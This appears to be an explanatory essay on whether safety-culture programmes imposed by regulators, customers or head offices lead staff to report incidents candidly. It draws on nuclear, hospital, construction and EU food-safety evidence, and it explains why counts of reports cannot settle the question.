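# Do imposed safety-culture programmes produce candid incident reporting?

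## What are safety-culture programmes, and what does it mean to impose one?

A safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation treats danger. Scholars dispute whether anyone can manage it, but many organisations try to change theirs through a safety-culture programme, a planned set of training, messages, surveys, rules and reporting channels. Nuclear plants, railways, hospitals, oil companies and food factories all run such programmes. Staff sometimes start a programme themselves, but often a regulator, a customer, an auditor or senior management demands it. The programme is then imposed, because the people whose behaviour it is meant to change did not start it.

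Those who impose safety-culture programmes want fewer accidents, and they want to learn about events that staff know of but managers never hear about. These include incidents, which caused harm or breached a safety limit, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Reporting is candid when people tell what they know promptly, accurately and completely, including facts that embarrass them or their employer. Under-reporting is the gap between the incidents people know of and those they report. It is hard to establish whether an imposed programme narrows that gap, partly because unreported events leave no entry to count.

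### From Chernobyl to the consultants

The term "safety culture" first appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), according to the foreword of the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The agency's panel of experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, wrote the 1986 report after a review meeting in Vienna that August, four months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. The group expanded on the idea in 1988, but people still interpreted the term differently, and nobody had guidance on how to assess a safety culture.

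The 1991 report defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes nuclear plant safety an overriding priority and gives it the attention its significance warrants. *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture* (Rolina, 2018) still took this definition as the starting point for railways. The group divided safety culture into a framework, for which the management hierarchy is responsible, and the response of staff at all levels to that framework. It conceded that attitudes are intangible and proposed to judge them by their tangible signs. Most later surveys and audits also infer attitudes from such signs, but an organisation can produce the signs without the attitudes. The group anticipated this problem. It warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and it expected every organisation to answer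 that it already did all this.

Seven years later IAEA (1998) still found that nobody had adequately summarised how to put the principle into practice, but the phrase spread anyway. For *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) searched newspaper, law and scholarly databases and found no references to it before 1980, but 570 in the decade before 2000 and more than 2,250 articles between 2000 and 2007. Accident investigators did much to spread it. They or later commentators named a deficient safety culture as a cause of the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout.

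Safety culture had also become something to sell. Jean-Christophe Le Coze, in *How safety culture can make us think*, describes a "safety market" in which consultants, academics, publishers, regulators and industrial firms trade ideas and methods. One of its most successful products is the maturity ladder, a chart that in one common version climbs from a "pathological" culture through reactive, rule-bound and proactive ones to a "generative" culture that learns. Le Coze thinks the ladder succeeds because managers grasp it at a glance, it gives them a sense of control and evidence that they care, it fits any industry, and certifiers and regulators can use it too. He has no figures for the size of the market and argues by analogy with research on management fashions. Some critics also work in this market, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who would abandon the term "safety culture"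 altogether but consults for multinationals. The ladder may still work, but the attractions Le Coze lists are for the manager who buys it, and none of them depends on whether staff report more.

### What happens in a programme

A typical programme starts with a survey asking staff how far they agree that, for example, managers put safety before output or that people can raise concerns. This measures safety climate, which is what staff say about safety at one moment. "Safety Culture", a chapter in the National Academies' study of the US offshore oil and gas industry, treats climate as a snapshot of the surface and culture as the underlying assumptions that people have long since stopped noticing. In practice, programmes use climate surveys to assess culture because questionnaires are cheaper and quicker than fieldwork. The US nuclear industry and its regulator, for instance, list ten traits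 of a healthy safety culture and assess them with a climate survey.

Senior executives consistently rate their organisation's culture more highly than middle managers and front-line workers do, so an average score may hide important disagreements between them. Le Coze recounts a case from the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen in which an offshore platform had rather good questionnaire results. A near-catastrophe followed within months, and the inquiry found something quite different from what the survey had shown.

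Messages from senior management come next. Under the IAEA's 1991 scheme, the operator gives all staff a written policy stating that plant safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary, and senior managers must then show that they mean it. Managers and the workforce then receive training. The programme also needs a reporting channel, such as a form, a database or a telephone line. Many employers add a speak-up channel, which lets people raise concerns inside the organisation, sometimes anonymously. Somebody has to read what comes in, decide what to do about it and, in a well-run system, tell the reporter what changed.

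The last step is an audit of safety practices. In the IAEA scheme, an independent unit inside the company carries it out and reports to senior management. The 1991 report also has an appendix of questions for self-examination, with a warning against using them as a yes/no checklist. The cycle then begins again. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes a more recent IAEA model that takes organisations through setting goals, making changes and measuring progress.

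### Why anyone expects honest reports from this

The usual account of safety culture comes from the British psychologist James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In the National Academies summary, a safety culture in Reason's sense arises from four others: an informed culture, a reporting culture, a just culture and a learning culture. On this account, an organisation can avoid disaster only if it has an informed culture, in which the people who run it know its present state, including where its defences have weakened. Accidents are too rare to teach them this, so they also need a reporting culture, in which people who were present report errors and near misses. People will not volunteer their own mistakes to someone who will punish them for it, so reporting depends on a just culture, which does not punish honest error but keeps sanctions for recklessness. In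 a learning culture, the organisation then makes the changes that the reports show are needed.

This is a theory about reporting, and each step in it can fail separately. A worker may fear punishment, may trust the policy but think reporting is a waste of time because nothing changed after the last report, or may not have noticed that anything was wrong. A company can issue a just-culture policy in a day, but the policy does not itself create psychological safety, a group's belief that its members can admit a mistake or raise a concern without being punished or humiliated. Staff form that belief largely from what they saw happen to the last person who spoke up.

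Candid reporting is the hard part of an imposed programme, because the manager who receives the reports usually controls pay, promotion and dismissal, and now also has to satisfy someone higher up.

### Silbey's objection and the practitioners' answer

Silbey's review distinguishes three conceptions of safety culture. In the first, culture is a causal attitude: individuals' beliefs about safety produce their behaviour, and a survey can measure those beliefs. In the second, culture is an engineered organisation. Her main example is research on "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers credit the safety of these organisations to back-up systems, decisions made close to the work, heavy training and constant learning from error. In both of these conceptions, culture is an instrument that management can adjust.

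In the third conception, culture is emergent. It consists of the meanings people use to make sense of their work. They remake these meanings continually as they work, often in conflict with one another, so nobody can install such a culture. According to Le Coze, the disaster researcher Barry Turner and his colleagues warned as early as 1989 that culture is not something to be "bolted on" to an organisation after a weekend course.

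The third conception implies that people must recognise something as an event before they can report it, a point Reason's chain does not emphasise. Silbey cites Thomas Beamish's study of an oil field at the Guadalupe Dunes in California, where pipes leaked for 38 years. The responsible agencies were ready for sudden, dramatic spills, but the slow leak fitted none of their categories and became routine. Protection from punishment would not by itself have produced a report in this case.

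Silbey objects to the first two conceptions on political grounds, arguing that they tend to put responsibility on the workers with the least authority by making safety a matter of attitude and conduct. She found hardly any mention of power, conflicting interests or inequality in the literature that promotes safety culture. She connects the rise of safety culture with the weakening of unions, regulators and injury lawsuits, which had spread the costs of accidents and given others a reason to prevent them. Her count of articles cannot establish that connection, and she claims only an "elective affinity", meaning that the two go together without one necessarily causing the other.

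Her examples only partly support the charge. After the Clapham Junction rail crash in London, which killed 35 people in 1988, the judge called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime. Silbey reads this as a focus on the labourers. But managers decide who is hired and how long they work, and Silbey herself treats overtime as a management policy when she discusses Texas City, where 15 people died. BP cited worker fatigue as a root cause of that accident, and an independent panel traced the fatigue to the company's habit of using overtime instead of hiring. The panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages and placed the responsibility with the corporate board, so the term can also be used to hold leaders responsible. The charge fits best where a company uses attitude surveys to diagnose its own workforce.

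Her point about power is harder to answer when it comes to information. Junior staff often have the critical knowledge but cannot get their superiors to take it seriously. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014), in *Setting culture apart*, give the example of hospital programmes that train surgical teams to question the senior surgeon. The training does not change the hierarchy, and a trainee surgeon still needs a letter of recommendation from the person they have just learned to challenge. Myers, Nyce and Dekker add that some observers see consultancy on just culture as a way for hospital managers to regain control over staff, after a period when inquiries tended to blame the system. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not count who spoke up before and after such training.

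Practitioners reply that structures and leadership do change habits, given time. Reason himself thought a safety culture "emerges gradually" from persistently applied practical measures. The National Academies chapter cites several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) in which a stronger safety culture is associated with safer behaviour and fewer accidents and injuries. It also cites offshore research that links staff attitudes to fewer hydrocarbon leaks. In a passage that Le Coze quotes, Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who helped to develop the maturity ladder, calls the theorists' fine distinctions "too fragile" to base a working system on. Even Silbey's review contains support for the practitioners. It reports Diane Vaughan's comparison of the US space agency NASA with air traffic control, where staff routinely and openly discuss the most minor mishaps and so are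 quicker to notice trouble.

Most of this evidence is about accidents and behaviour, not candour. Injury counts are often made up of reports, so a low count may mean that work is safe or that workers are not reporting injuries. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. The National Academies committee cites Silbey in warning that programmes should not shift responsibility from management to workers, and Silbey does not deny that organisation matters. The two sides disagree about whether a programme can do much while discipline, promotion and workload stay the same.

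### Who imposes, and candour towards whom

The law or a regulator, a customer, or a company's own head office may impose a safety-culture programme. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared in 1989 that plant managers have a duty to foster a safety culture, and Norway's petroleum regulations now require one. Among customers, an oil company may set terms for its drilling contractors, for example, while food manufacturers answer both to food law and to auditors whose certificates their retail customers demand. Hired consultants often design the programmes that head office imposes. A regulator can fine or close a plant and a customer can take its business elsewhere, whereas head office can put pressure on individual managers and workers through appraisals, bonuses and dismissal.

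The outsiders who impose these programmes are all at some distance from the work, so they have to judge by what they can see: policy statements, training records, survey scores, perhaps the number of reports. This encourages symbolic compliance, which is adopting the visible signs of a required practice without changing the work it should govern. Staff may also see the outsiders as interfering without understanding the job. The National Academies chapter mentions "mock bureaucracies", sets of safety rules that nobody respects or enforces.

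Staff being candid with their employer is different from the employer being candid with regulators, customers and the public. A just-culture policy addresses the first but does not directly address the second, where the organisation is the one with something to lose.

The founding document of safety culture is a case of the second kind. The expert group drew the main body of its 1986 report from what Soviet specialists told the Vienna meeting, an account that participants found "frank and open" but that was incomplete. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the official Soviet account stressed the operators' flagrant violations of the rules, even though the reactor lacked secondary containment and its design could speed up the chain reaction as cooling water turned to steam. The Soviet experts did not hide those features, but they gave more weight to the operators'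 conduct. The group called its conclusions provisional, and the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) later updated them with information that had come out since the meeting, while standing by the general conclusions about the causes.

The two kinds of candour can also conflict. Silbey draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied once-secret archives on accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. Fear of publicity, worry about surveillance and rivalry between and within the armed services had made the military secretive about what went wrong, and Sagan found that analysts and senior officers learned nothing from one incident to the next. Secrecy towards outsiders had also disrupted the flow of information within the military. A duty to disclose may also make internal reports less candid, since people who expect a regulator to read the incident file have a reason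 to write less in it.

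## How can anyone tell whether incident reports are candid?

Anyone who runs a reporting channel can count what comes in, and the count is easy to show to a regulator or a head office. But a rising count may mean that staff have become more open or that more is going wrong, and a falling one may mean safer work or frightened workers. A simple identity shows why the number alone cannot settle the matter:

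R = N × d × p

Here R is the number of reports in a year, and N is the number of incidents and near misses that actually happened. Of those events, d is the share that staff noticed and recognised as worth reporting, and p is the share of these that someone then reported. This assumes that each report concerns a different event and that nobody invents events. Under-reporting lowers p, whereas the slow oil leak at the Guadalupe Dunes was largely a failure to notice a problem or recognise it as worth reporting, which lowers d.

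Take an invented plant with 200 events a year. Staff notice half of them and report 40% of what they notice, which gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 40 reports. Four different changes would have these effects:

| | Events (N) | Share noticed (d) | Share of those reported (p) | Reports (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40 |
| After a programme that helps | 160 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 58 |
| After a programme that silences | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 |
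| Work becomes more dangerous, nothing else changes | 288 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 58 |
| Work becomes safer, nothing else changes | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 |

The helpful programme cuts events by a fifth but raises the number of reports by 44%, to 58. The silencing programme halves the number of reports, to 20, while the plant stays just as dangerous. Managers would also see 58 reports if the plant had become more dangerous, and 20 if events had halved, so they can't tell from the count alone which has happened.

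*Wet Bulb Globe Temperature and Recorded Occupational Injury Rates among Sugarcane Harvesters* reports that recorded injuries fell markedly over four harvest seasons at an agribusiness in Guatemala that had hired a corporate safety manager and strengthened its training. The paper suggests that this investment may explain the fall. But the recorded rate, 1.84 injuries per 100 workers a year, was far below the 5.2 for crop harvesters in the United States, and the paper suggests that severe under-reporting could be the reason. The company's safety-culture programme encouraged reporting, but the harvesters were paid by how much cane they cut, so stopping to report a minor injury cost them money.

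Even a high p would not prove candour, because candid reports must also be accurate and complete. A report that leaves out the embarrassing part counts the same as a full one.

### Edmondson's eight hospital units

The best-known indication that a high number of incident reports can be a good sign comes from Amy Edmondson, who joined a Harvard research team on medication errors in the early 1990s. She expected well-led hospital units to make fewer errors, but her 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* reported the opposite, according to Psych Safety's summary of the same name.

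She studied eight units, randomly selected from two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. The rate of errors that harmed a patient or could have done so ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 returned a questionnaire about their unit and its nurse manager. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error figures nor the questionnaires, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes.

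Units whose staff thought well of the nurse manager's coaching had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The link became slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for the severity of illness, so sicker patients did not explain it. Her explanation was that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that staff in the well-led units were more willing.

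The blind ranking supported her, since it closely matched the error rates except for one unit. She also split the errors by how the investigators had found them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors found only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. This is roughly what you would expect if good coaching raised p and had little to do with N.

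But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a strong link, no link, or even a moderate one in the opposite direction. Edmondson's direct measure of willingness to report correlated at only 0.55 with the error rate, which missed her threshold for significance. She wrote that actual errors were "confounded inextricably" with detected ones, and she did not claim to have shown that open units make fewer mistakes.

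Her result also does not mean that more reports always indicate a better unit. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) developed a questionnaire on the behaviour thought to underlie a safety culture in nursing units. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors, which Vogus and Sutcliffe took as a sign of safer care. The two studies need not conflict, because a good unit may have both a lower N and a higher p, and its count of reports will rise or fall depending on which difference is larger.

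Nobody had introduced a safety-culture programme in Edmondson's units. They differed because their managers treated mistakes differently. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who said that after making an error she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Edmondson told the magazine that this was a local effect, not one of organisational culture, and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. If she is right, a programme from head office has to change how each ward manager reacts to bad news, and a hospital-wide average may not show whether it has.

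### Matching injury logs to medical claims

Estimating p requires evidence about events from a source other than the reports. For injuries, medical insurance claims are one such source, because a worker who needs treatment may file a claim even if the employer never logs the injury.

Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti used this method in 2008 on 38 contractors at a large construction site in the north-western United States. They surveyed 1,390 employees to measure each firm's safety climate. They then compared the injury logs that the firms kept for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, with medical claims under an insurance scheme run by the site's owner. The firms had reported 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year. They had left out another 10.90 per 100, more than three-quarters of the injuries that belonged in the logs.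 CPWR's *Topics in Construction Safety and Health*, a bibliography from a construction research centre, reprints the study's abstract.

Even firms with a positive safety climate left out 47% of eligible injuries from their logs, and firms with a poor one left out 81%. At those rates, if two firms each had 14 injuries per 100 workers, the firm with the positive climate would log about seven of them and the other fewer than three. An inspector who compared the logs would wrongly choose to visit the firm with the positive climate.

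These figures mostly measure employers' candour towards the regulator, although *Accident under-reporting and safety climate*, a page from Probst's laboratory at Washington State University, notes that workers also fail to tell their employers about accidents. Workers who file a claim for a work injury have usually told somebody at work already. Claims matching therefore provides little information about the workers who kept quiet, whose behaviour a safety-culture programme is supposed to change.

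This method also misses any injury that never produces a work-related claim. Hester Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed 1,155 union carpenters in Washington State in a 2015 study that CPWR also lists. More than three-quarters felt they could report an injury to their supervisor without retribution, yet nearly half thought it best not to report minor injuries and felt pressure to use their private insurance for work injuries. The method doesn't work for near misses, because nobody needs treatment.

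Employers may also leave injuries out of their logs without meaning to conceal them. For *Exploring the relationship between employer recordkeeping and underreporting in the BLS Survey*, Wuellner and Bonauto (2014) interviewed the people who keep injury records at workplaces in Washington State and found that 90% did not comply with OSHA's record-keeping rules. Poor paperwork probably explains some of the gap between claims and logs. Bonuses and injury targets can also give people a reason to leave injuries out.

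### Comparing reports with patients' records

Hospitals have more to check reports against, because staff record what happens to each patient whether or not anyone files an incident report. Reviewers can read a sample of these records, identify the cases of harm and check how many are in the hospital's reporting system. The cases they find give an independent estimate of N, and dividing the number of matching reports by that estimate gives d × p. In the invented plant, d × p is 0.20 at the start, 0.36 after the helpful programme and 0.10 after the silencing one. It stays at 0.20 if only the danger of the work changes, so a good record review could distinguish cases that look the same in the report count.

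The inspector general of the US health department did this on a national scale. Its reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The office then asked the hospitals about 266 of those events. Hospitals had not captured 49% of them, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the share captured at 14%. That figure covered incident reporting systems alone, whereas HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance, so the difference between the two studies does not show that staff became more forthcoming.

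Record review alone cannot show whether staff failed to recognise harm or recognised it and did not report it. The inspector general also asked why hospitals had missed events. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that for 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. Training those staff to recognise harm might have produced more reports than a promise not to punish them.

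Records also have gaps. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, reviewers found adverse events (harm from care rather than from illness) in the records of 441 patients. There were incident reports, complaints or claims about 348 patients in the same sample. Only 16 patients were in both groups, and staff had reported only 2% of the adverse events that the reviewers found. But the review had found no adverse event for the other 332 patients with a report, complaint or claim. Some of those reports may have concerned near misses, which a search for harm would miss.

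The reviewers do not always agree. Many use a list of triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result, to pick out records for closer reading. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review that put their average agreement at 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough to show that a hospital misses most harm, but it could make a modest improvement after a programme hard to detect.

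### Asking staff what they left out

The most direct way to estimate p is to ask people in confidence what happened to them and how much of it they reported. They can answer only about events they noticed, so the estimate does not depend on d.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, surveyed nurses at an infectious disease hospital in China. Of 1,110 eligible nurses, 872 responded, and 392 of them had had at least one needlestick, splash or similar exposure in the previous 12 months. They recalled 747 exposures and had not formally reported 373 of them, almost exactly half. These exposures put the nurses' own health at risk, so underreporting is not limited to harm people have done to others.

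Nurses who rated the safety climate one standard deviation higher were 23% less likely to have left an exposure unreported. But 42% of all the nurses knew the reporting procedure vaguely at best, and those nurses were 56% more likely to have left one unreported. An employer can correct this under-reporting by explaining the procedure, without changing anyone's beliefs about blame.

Nurses who hid an exposure from the hospital out of fear might also hide it from a survey like this, in which case the true p is lower than one half. Only 41% of the nurses surveyed were very or completely confident that their answers were anonymous, and 14% were not confident at all. The survey also relies on memory. Zwerling et al. (1995) note that recall bias in injury surveys generally grows with the length of the recall period, and people forget near misses especially fast.

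Dividing the d × p from a record review by the p from a survey would give d if both covered the same events, but they rarely do. A reviewer would not expect to find a nurse's needlestick injury in a patient's chart, for example. The systematic review *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* found that the level of under-reporting varies with the method used to measure it. The 49% from American hospitals and the 50% from the Chinese nurses are therefore not measurements of the same thing. To judge a programme, an investigator would have to apply the same method in the same places before and after it.

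### A good climate is not the effect of a programme

The studies of Probst's contractors and the Chinese nurses both suggest that reporting is fuller where the climate is better. This correlation doesn't establish that a safety-culture programme required by a regulator or customer improves the climate, or that a better climate makes people report more. Both would have to be true before we could conclude that requiring a programme leads to fuller reporting.

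The influence may run the other way, since workers who report a hazard and see it fixed will probably rate their employer's safety climate more highly afterwards. Injury research has had a similar problem with timing. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2016) notes that many studies compared a climate survey with injuries that had happened before the survey. Or some other factor may affect both climate and reporting. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) criticises earlier studies for rarely controlling for how hazardous each industry was. Among the Chinese nurses, those without permanent contracts were 30% more likely to have left an exposure unreported, even after adjustment for climate, and a programme of messages and training does not change job security.

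Supervisors may affect reporting more than an organisation's general safety climate does. *Organizational safety climate* surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that supervisors' enforcement of safety was a more consistent predictor of how much employees left unreported than the organisation's climate was. This fits Edmondson's view that the important differences are local.

Some experimental evidence supports the first of the two claims. In a trial listed by CPWR, researchers randomly chose four of eight building sites to receive B-SAFE, a programme of safety communication and recognition. After about five months, the adjusted difference in climate score was 1.64 points on a 50-point scale in favour of the B-SAFE sites. The effect is real but small, and it is on the climate score, not the share of injuries that workers reported. The evidence for training people to speak up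 is weaker. Eight weeks after fall-prevention classes in Las Vegas that included assertiveness practice, only 2% of the construction workers interviewed said they had used the assertiveness training at work.

Probst's study also did not examine what happens when firms with poor safety climates are ordered to improve them. Once a customer or regulator demands evidence of a good culture, a firm has a reason to improve the evidence, whether or not the culture improves. Emily Sparer and colleagues, also in the CPWR bibliography, compared 68 construction companies' scores in a contractor safety assessment scheme with how 401 of their workers rated the safety climate. The ratings did not differ significantly between workers at high-scoring and low-scoring companies. An outsider who relied on the scores would have learned little about the climate, let alone about whether incident reports were candid.

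A convincing test would introduce a programme in some units and not others, then measure reports and events separately in both. Veeva's *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes such a trial, designed by Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles for 20 nursing units. It compares a new system with the hospital's existing incident reporting. The researchers plan to measure how often nurses report high-priority medication incidents and how many contributing factors they describe in each report, which is a rough measure of completeness. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, trained nurses and doctors will review records to find medication events, whether or not anyone reported them. If reports rose while events stayed level or fell, that would be good evidence of a higher d × p. Results do not seem to be out yet. The ten units that receive the new system also choose which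 events are priorities for prevention, so even a clear success would not show what happens when an outsider makes that choice.

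## What happened when food businesses were required to have a safety culture?

Since March 2021, EU law has required food manufacturers, wholesalers and caterers to maintain a food safety culture and prove to inspectors that they have one. The most detailed account of how such a culture affects people at work comes from California, where the demand came from customers, auditors and lawyers. The fieldwork there ended before the EU introduced its requirement. Neither the European nor the Californian evidence includes figures on how much staff report, so both are only indirect evidence about candour.

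### How the duty arose

The Californian case began in 2006, when an outbreak of E. coli in bagged spinach killed five people and put more than a hundred in hospital. Baur's doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, *Ordering People and Nature through Food Safety Governance* (2016), reports that investigators traced the bacteria to a farm in San Benito County and presumed, but never proved, that faeces from feral pigs or nearby livestock had contaminated the crop. The industry lost an estimated $350 million in sales, and victims brought at least 76 lawsuits against the companies involved.

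The firms that pack and ship leafy greens responded by drafting safety rules with the state's agriculture department. By March 2007, firms handling 99% of the state's leafy greens had signed the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement (LGMA). Joining was voluntary for the firms, but members had to follow the rules and make their growers follow them, and state officials audited compliance. The agreement also governed hand-washing and hairnets for harvest crews, who had not chosen it. Large retail and food-service companies, worried about their own liability, wrote stricter standards into their contracts. Outsiders rarely see these standards, known in the trade as "super-metrics", because the buyers treat them as trade secrets.

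The US agriculture department's Economic Research Service talked to growers of five commodities in six regions. Those most confident about adapting to new federal rules already had a culture of food safety at their company. Comparing firms that cope well with firms that struggle would therefore partly measure differences that existed before any requirement.

Those federal rules came from the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which put farms under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the first time. The rules did not require a food safety culture. *New EU regulation defines food safety culture*, a note on the European rule by the law firm Hogan Lovells, pointed out that no FDA regulation or guidance defined the term. American growers heard about food safety culture from their customers, trainers and own industry.

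Food safety culture became an international standard in September 2020, when the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets global food standards, added it to its general principles of food hygiene. Six months later, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/382* (2021) added it to EU law. The preamble gives two reasons, the new global standard and the expectations of consumers and trade partners. It also states that several scientific publications have demonstrated the effect of food safety culture on food safety, but names none of them.

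### What a business must show an inspector

The regulation requires a business to "establish, maintain and provide evidence of" an appropriate food safety culture. Managers and all employees must be committed to safe food, and leaders must involve everyone in producing it. Employees must be aware of the hazards, and the business must have enough resources for hygienic work. Communication between all employees must be open and clear, "including communication of deviations and expectations". Managers must also ensure that staff are trained and supervised and that documentation is up to date. Inspectors should take account of the size and nature of the business.

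The words about deviations are the closest the law comes to requiring incident reports. A deviation could be a cold store that warmed up overnight, or a conveyor that still had traces of nuts on it when the next product came through. But the regulation does not define the term or specify a reporting channel, and the new chapter does not protect an employee who admits leaving the cold-store door open. The employer must provide the evidence, and minutes of a meeting on open communication are much easier to produce than evidence that people spoke openly at it.

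Five years on, the European Commission's *Overview report on the outcome of a survey in Member States* (2026) described how national authorities were enforcing the duty. All 27 member states replied. Eighteen said they checked food safety culture in at least some kinds of business, and nine said they did not. Most of the 18 checked it during ordinary inspections or broader audits. Only Austria ran separate audits of culture, in a single food sector.

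Some inspectors try to look beyond the paperwork by interviewing managers and junior staff, watching people work, considering anonymous tips and complaints, and noting how promptly a business obeys orders. One authority said it tried to find out whether training sessions were a formality. Another state had carried out no routine checks on culture but treated a history of serious violations as a sign of a bad culture. That approach would miss a factory with a clean record whose staff were afraid to speak up. It might even favour such a factory, because hidden violations do not appear in the record.

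Twenty-two states reported difficulties, most commonly a shortage of staff and money. Officials also complained that they had no objective criteria for judging a culture and no training in doing so. Some considered the checks an administrative burden with no tangible effect on food safety. One authority accepted that businesses with a good food safety culture do better in inspections but said it was still unclear whether the culture was the cause. The European Commission has now asked the European Food Safety Authority for a scientific opinion on food safety culture and its effect on microbiological safety, although the 2021 preamble treated that effect as already demonstrated.

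The violation counts have the same weakness as counts of incident reports. Four states reported a total of 3,273 violations in 2023. In 2024, those four and two others reported 1,264, which is 61% fewer. Businesses may have improved, but the authorities also carried out fewer checks in 2024, and several states were still changing how they recorded violations. The states that gave details listed missing training, missing procedures, and ordinary breaches of hygiene and traceability rules. None listed failure by staff to report something as a kind of violation.

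National authorities thought that large and medium-sized businesses had implemented the requirements better than small ones. Most based this view on inspections of things other than safety culture, and one large state explained that big companies did well because they had already adopted commercial audit standards. So private auditors, whom the business usually pays, may have more influence on food safety culture than public inspectors. No authority collects data on the culture problems those auditors find.

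### Whether a staff questionnaire can detect fear

The Commission's 2022 guidance proposes a climate survey, covering as many employees as possible, as one way to find the weak spots in a food safety culture. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland took up the idea in *Guidance Note 44 Food Safety Culture* (2025), which includes a self-assessment checklist and a questionnaire with a five-point scale. The note aims to help both businesses and the officials who inspect them. Its recommendations are not mandatory, but it presents them as tools for complying with the law.

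A questionnaire of this kind can show whether staff know the hygiene rules or think they have enough time to follow them. It is much less likely to show whether they would admit a mistake, because people who are afraid to report one may also hide their fear. Suppose that 40 of a factory's 100 workers are too frightened to report a mistake, and that 30 of them would also hide their fear on a form that their manager hands out. Only ten give an unfavourable answer, so 90% of the staff appear comfortable. If a harsher manager then arrives and the number of frightened workers rises to 60, of whom 50 hide it, the score stays at 90%.

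The numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Many of the Chinese nurses doubted that their answers were anonymous, even though they were answering researchers. A food business that uses its survey as evidence of compliance has a reason to want good scores, and its staff know this.

A bad score is more believable than a good one, since workers have little to gain by pretending to be afraid. The European Commission also notes that large businesses can compare results across divisions or branches, and a single branch with a bad score would be worth visiting. But the branch with the best score may have either the most open staff or the most frightened. An outside body that collected the answers and kept them from the employer could reduce this problem, but the EU regulation does not require one.

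### Training the harvest crews

Baur's dissertation shows how people on farms respond to food safety culture programmes. He watched harvests, interviewed managers and foremen, and attended training sessions for large growers, small farmers and organic producers. His research predates the EU duty, which would not have applied to these farms anyway because it excludes primary production. But customers, auditors and senior managers had imposed the programmes he studied, and he observed them in person, unlike most researchers on compliance.

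One February evening he joined a crew harvesting baby spinach in the desert near the Mexican border. Two workers walked ahead of the harvesting machine, looking for litter or signs of animals. If they saw anything, they gave the driver a hand signal and he lifted the blade over that part of the bed. This is about as fast as incident reporting can be. The workers also risked nothing by reporting, because a bird or rabbit was to blame.

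A grower could test this part of the system by placing a known number of harmless objects in the beds and counting how many the crew signals. This would directly estimate the share of events that workers notice and report. It would be a poor measure of candour, though, because reporting a plastic bottle that somebody else dropped is not embarrassing in the way that admitting to coming back from the toilet without washing would be.

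Foremen seem to differ in how they treat such lapses. One, whom Baur calls Luis, found the work more tense than it used to be but wasn't much worried by audits, and even saw them as a chance to show off his crew. Fernando, the foreman in the next field, felt the pressure more, but he had concluded that shouting at someone who had forgotten a hairnet or gloves was counter-productive. He handed over what the worker needed and talked to them about it later, in private. This is close to what Edmondson found in the hospital units where people spoke openly about errors, but Fernando described it as a way of keeping the crew's loyalty, not as something he had learned from a culture programme.

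In July 2013 Baur attended a workshop in Salinas where the LGMA introduced new training materials. About 25 people, mostly middle managers from firms that grow, handle or market greens, came to learn how to train their crews. Most said they held a training session twice a month, for 10 to 15 minutes, standing at the back of the harvest manager's pickup truck. Groups usually had 10 to 40 workers, but one participant trained up to 100 at a time. Sessions longer than ten minutes delayed the harvest, which could bring a reprimand from the farm's owner.

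Crews near the border changed so quickly that many workers could miss training sessions held every two weeks. The training materials were translated from English into Spanish, but many workers came from Zapotec or Mixtec communities in Mexico and spoke Spanish as a second language, if at all. Managers feared that the people who translated for them did not always know the safety practices. Workers who did not understand the training might not know which hazards to report.

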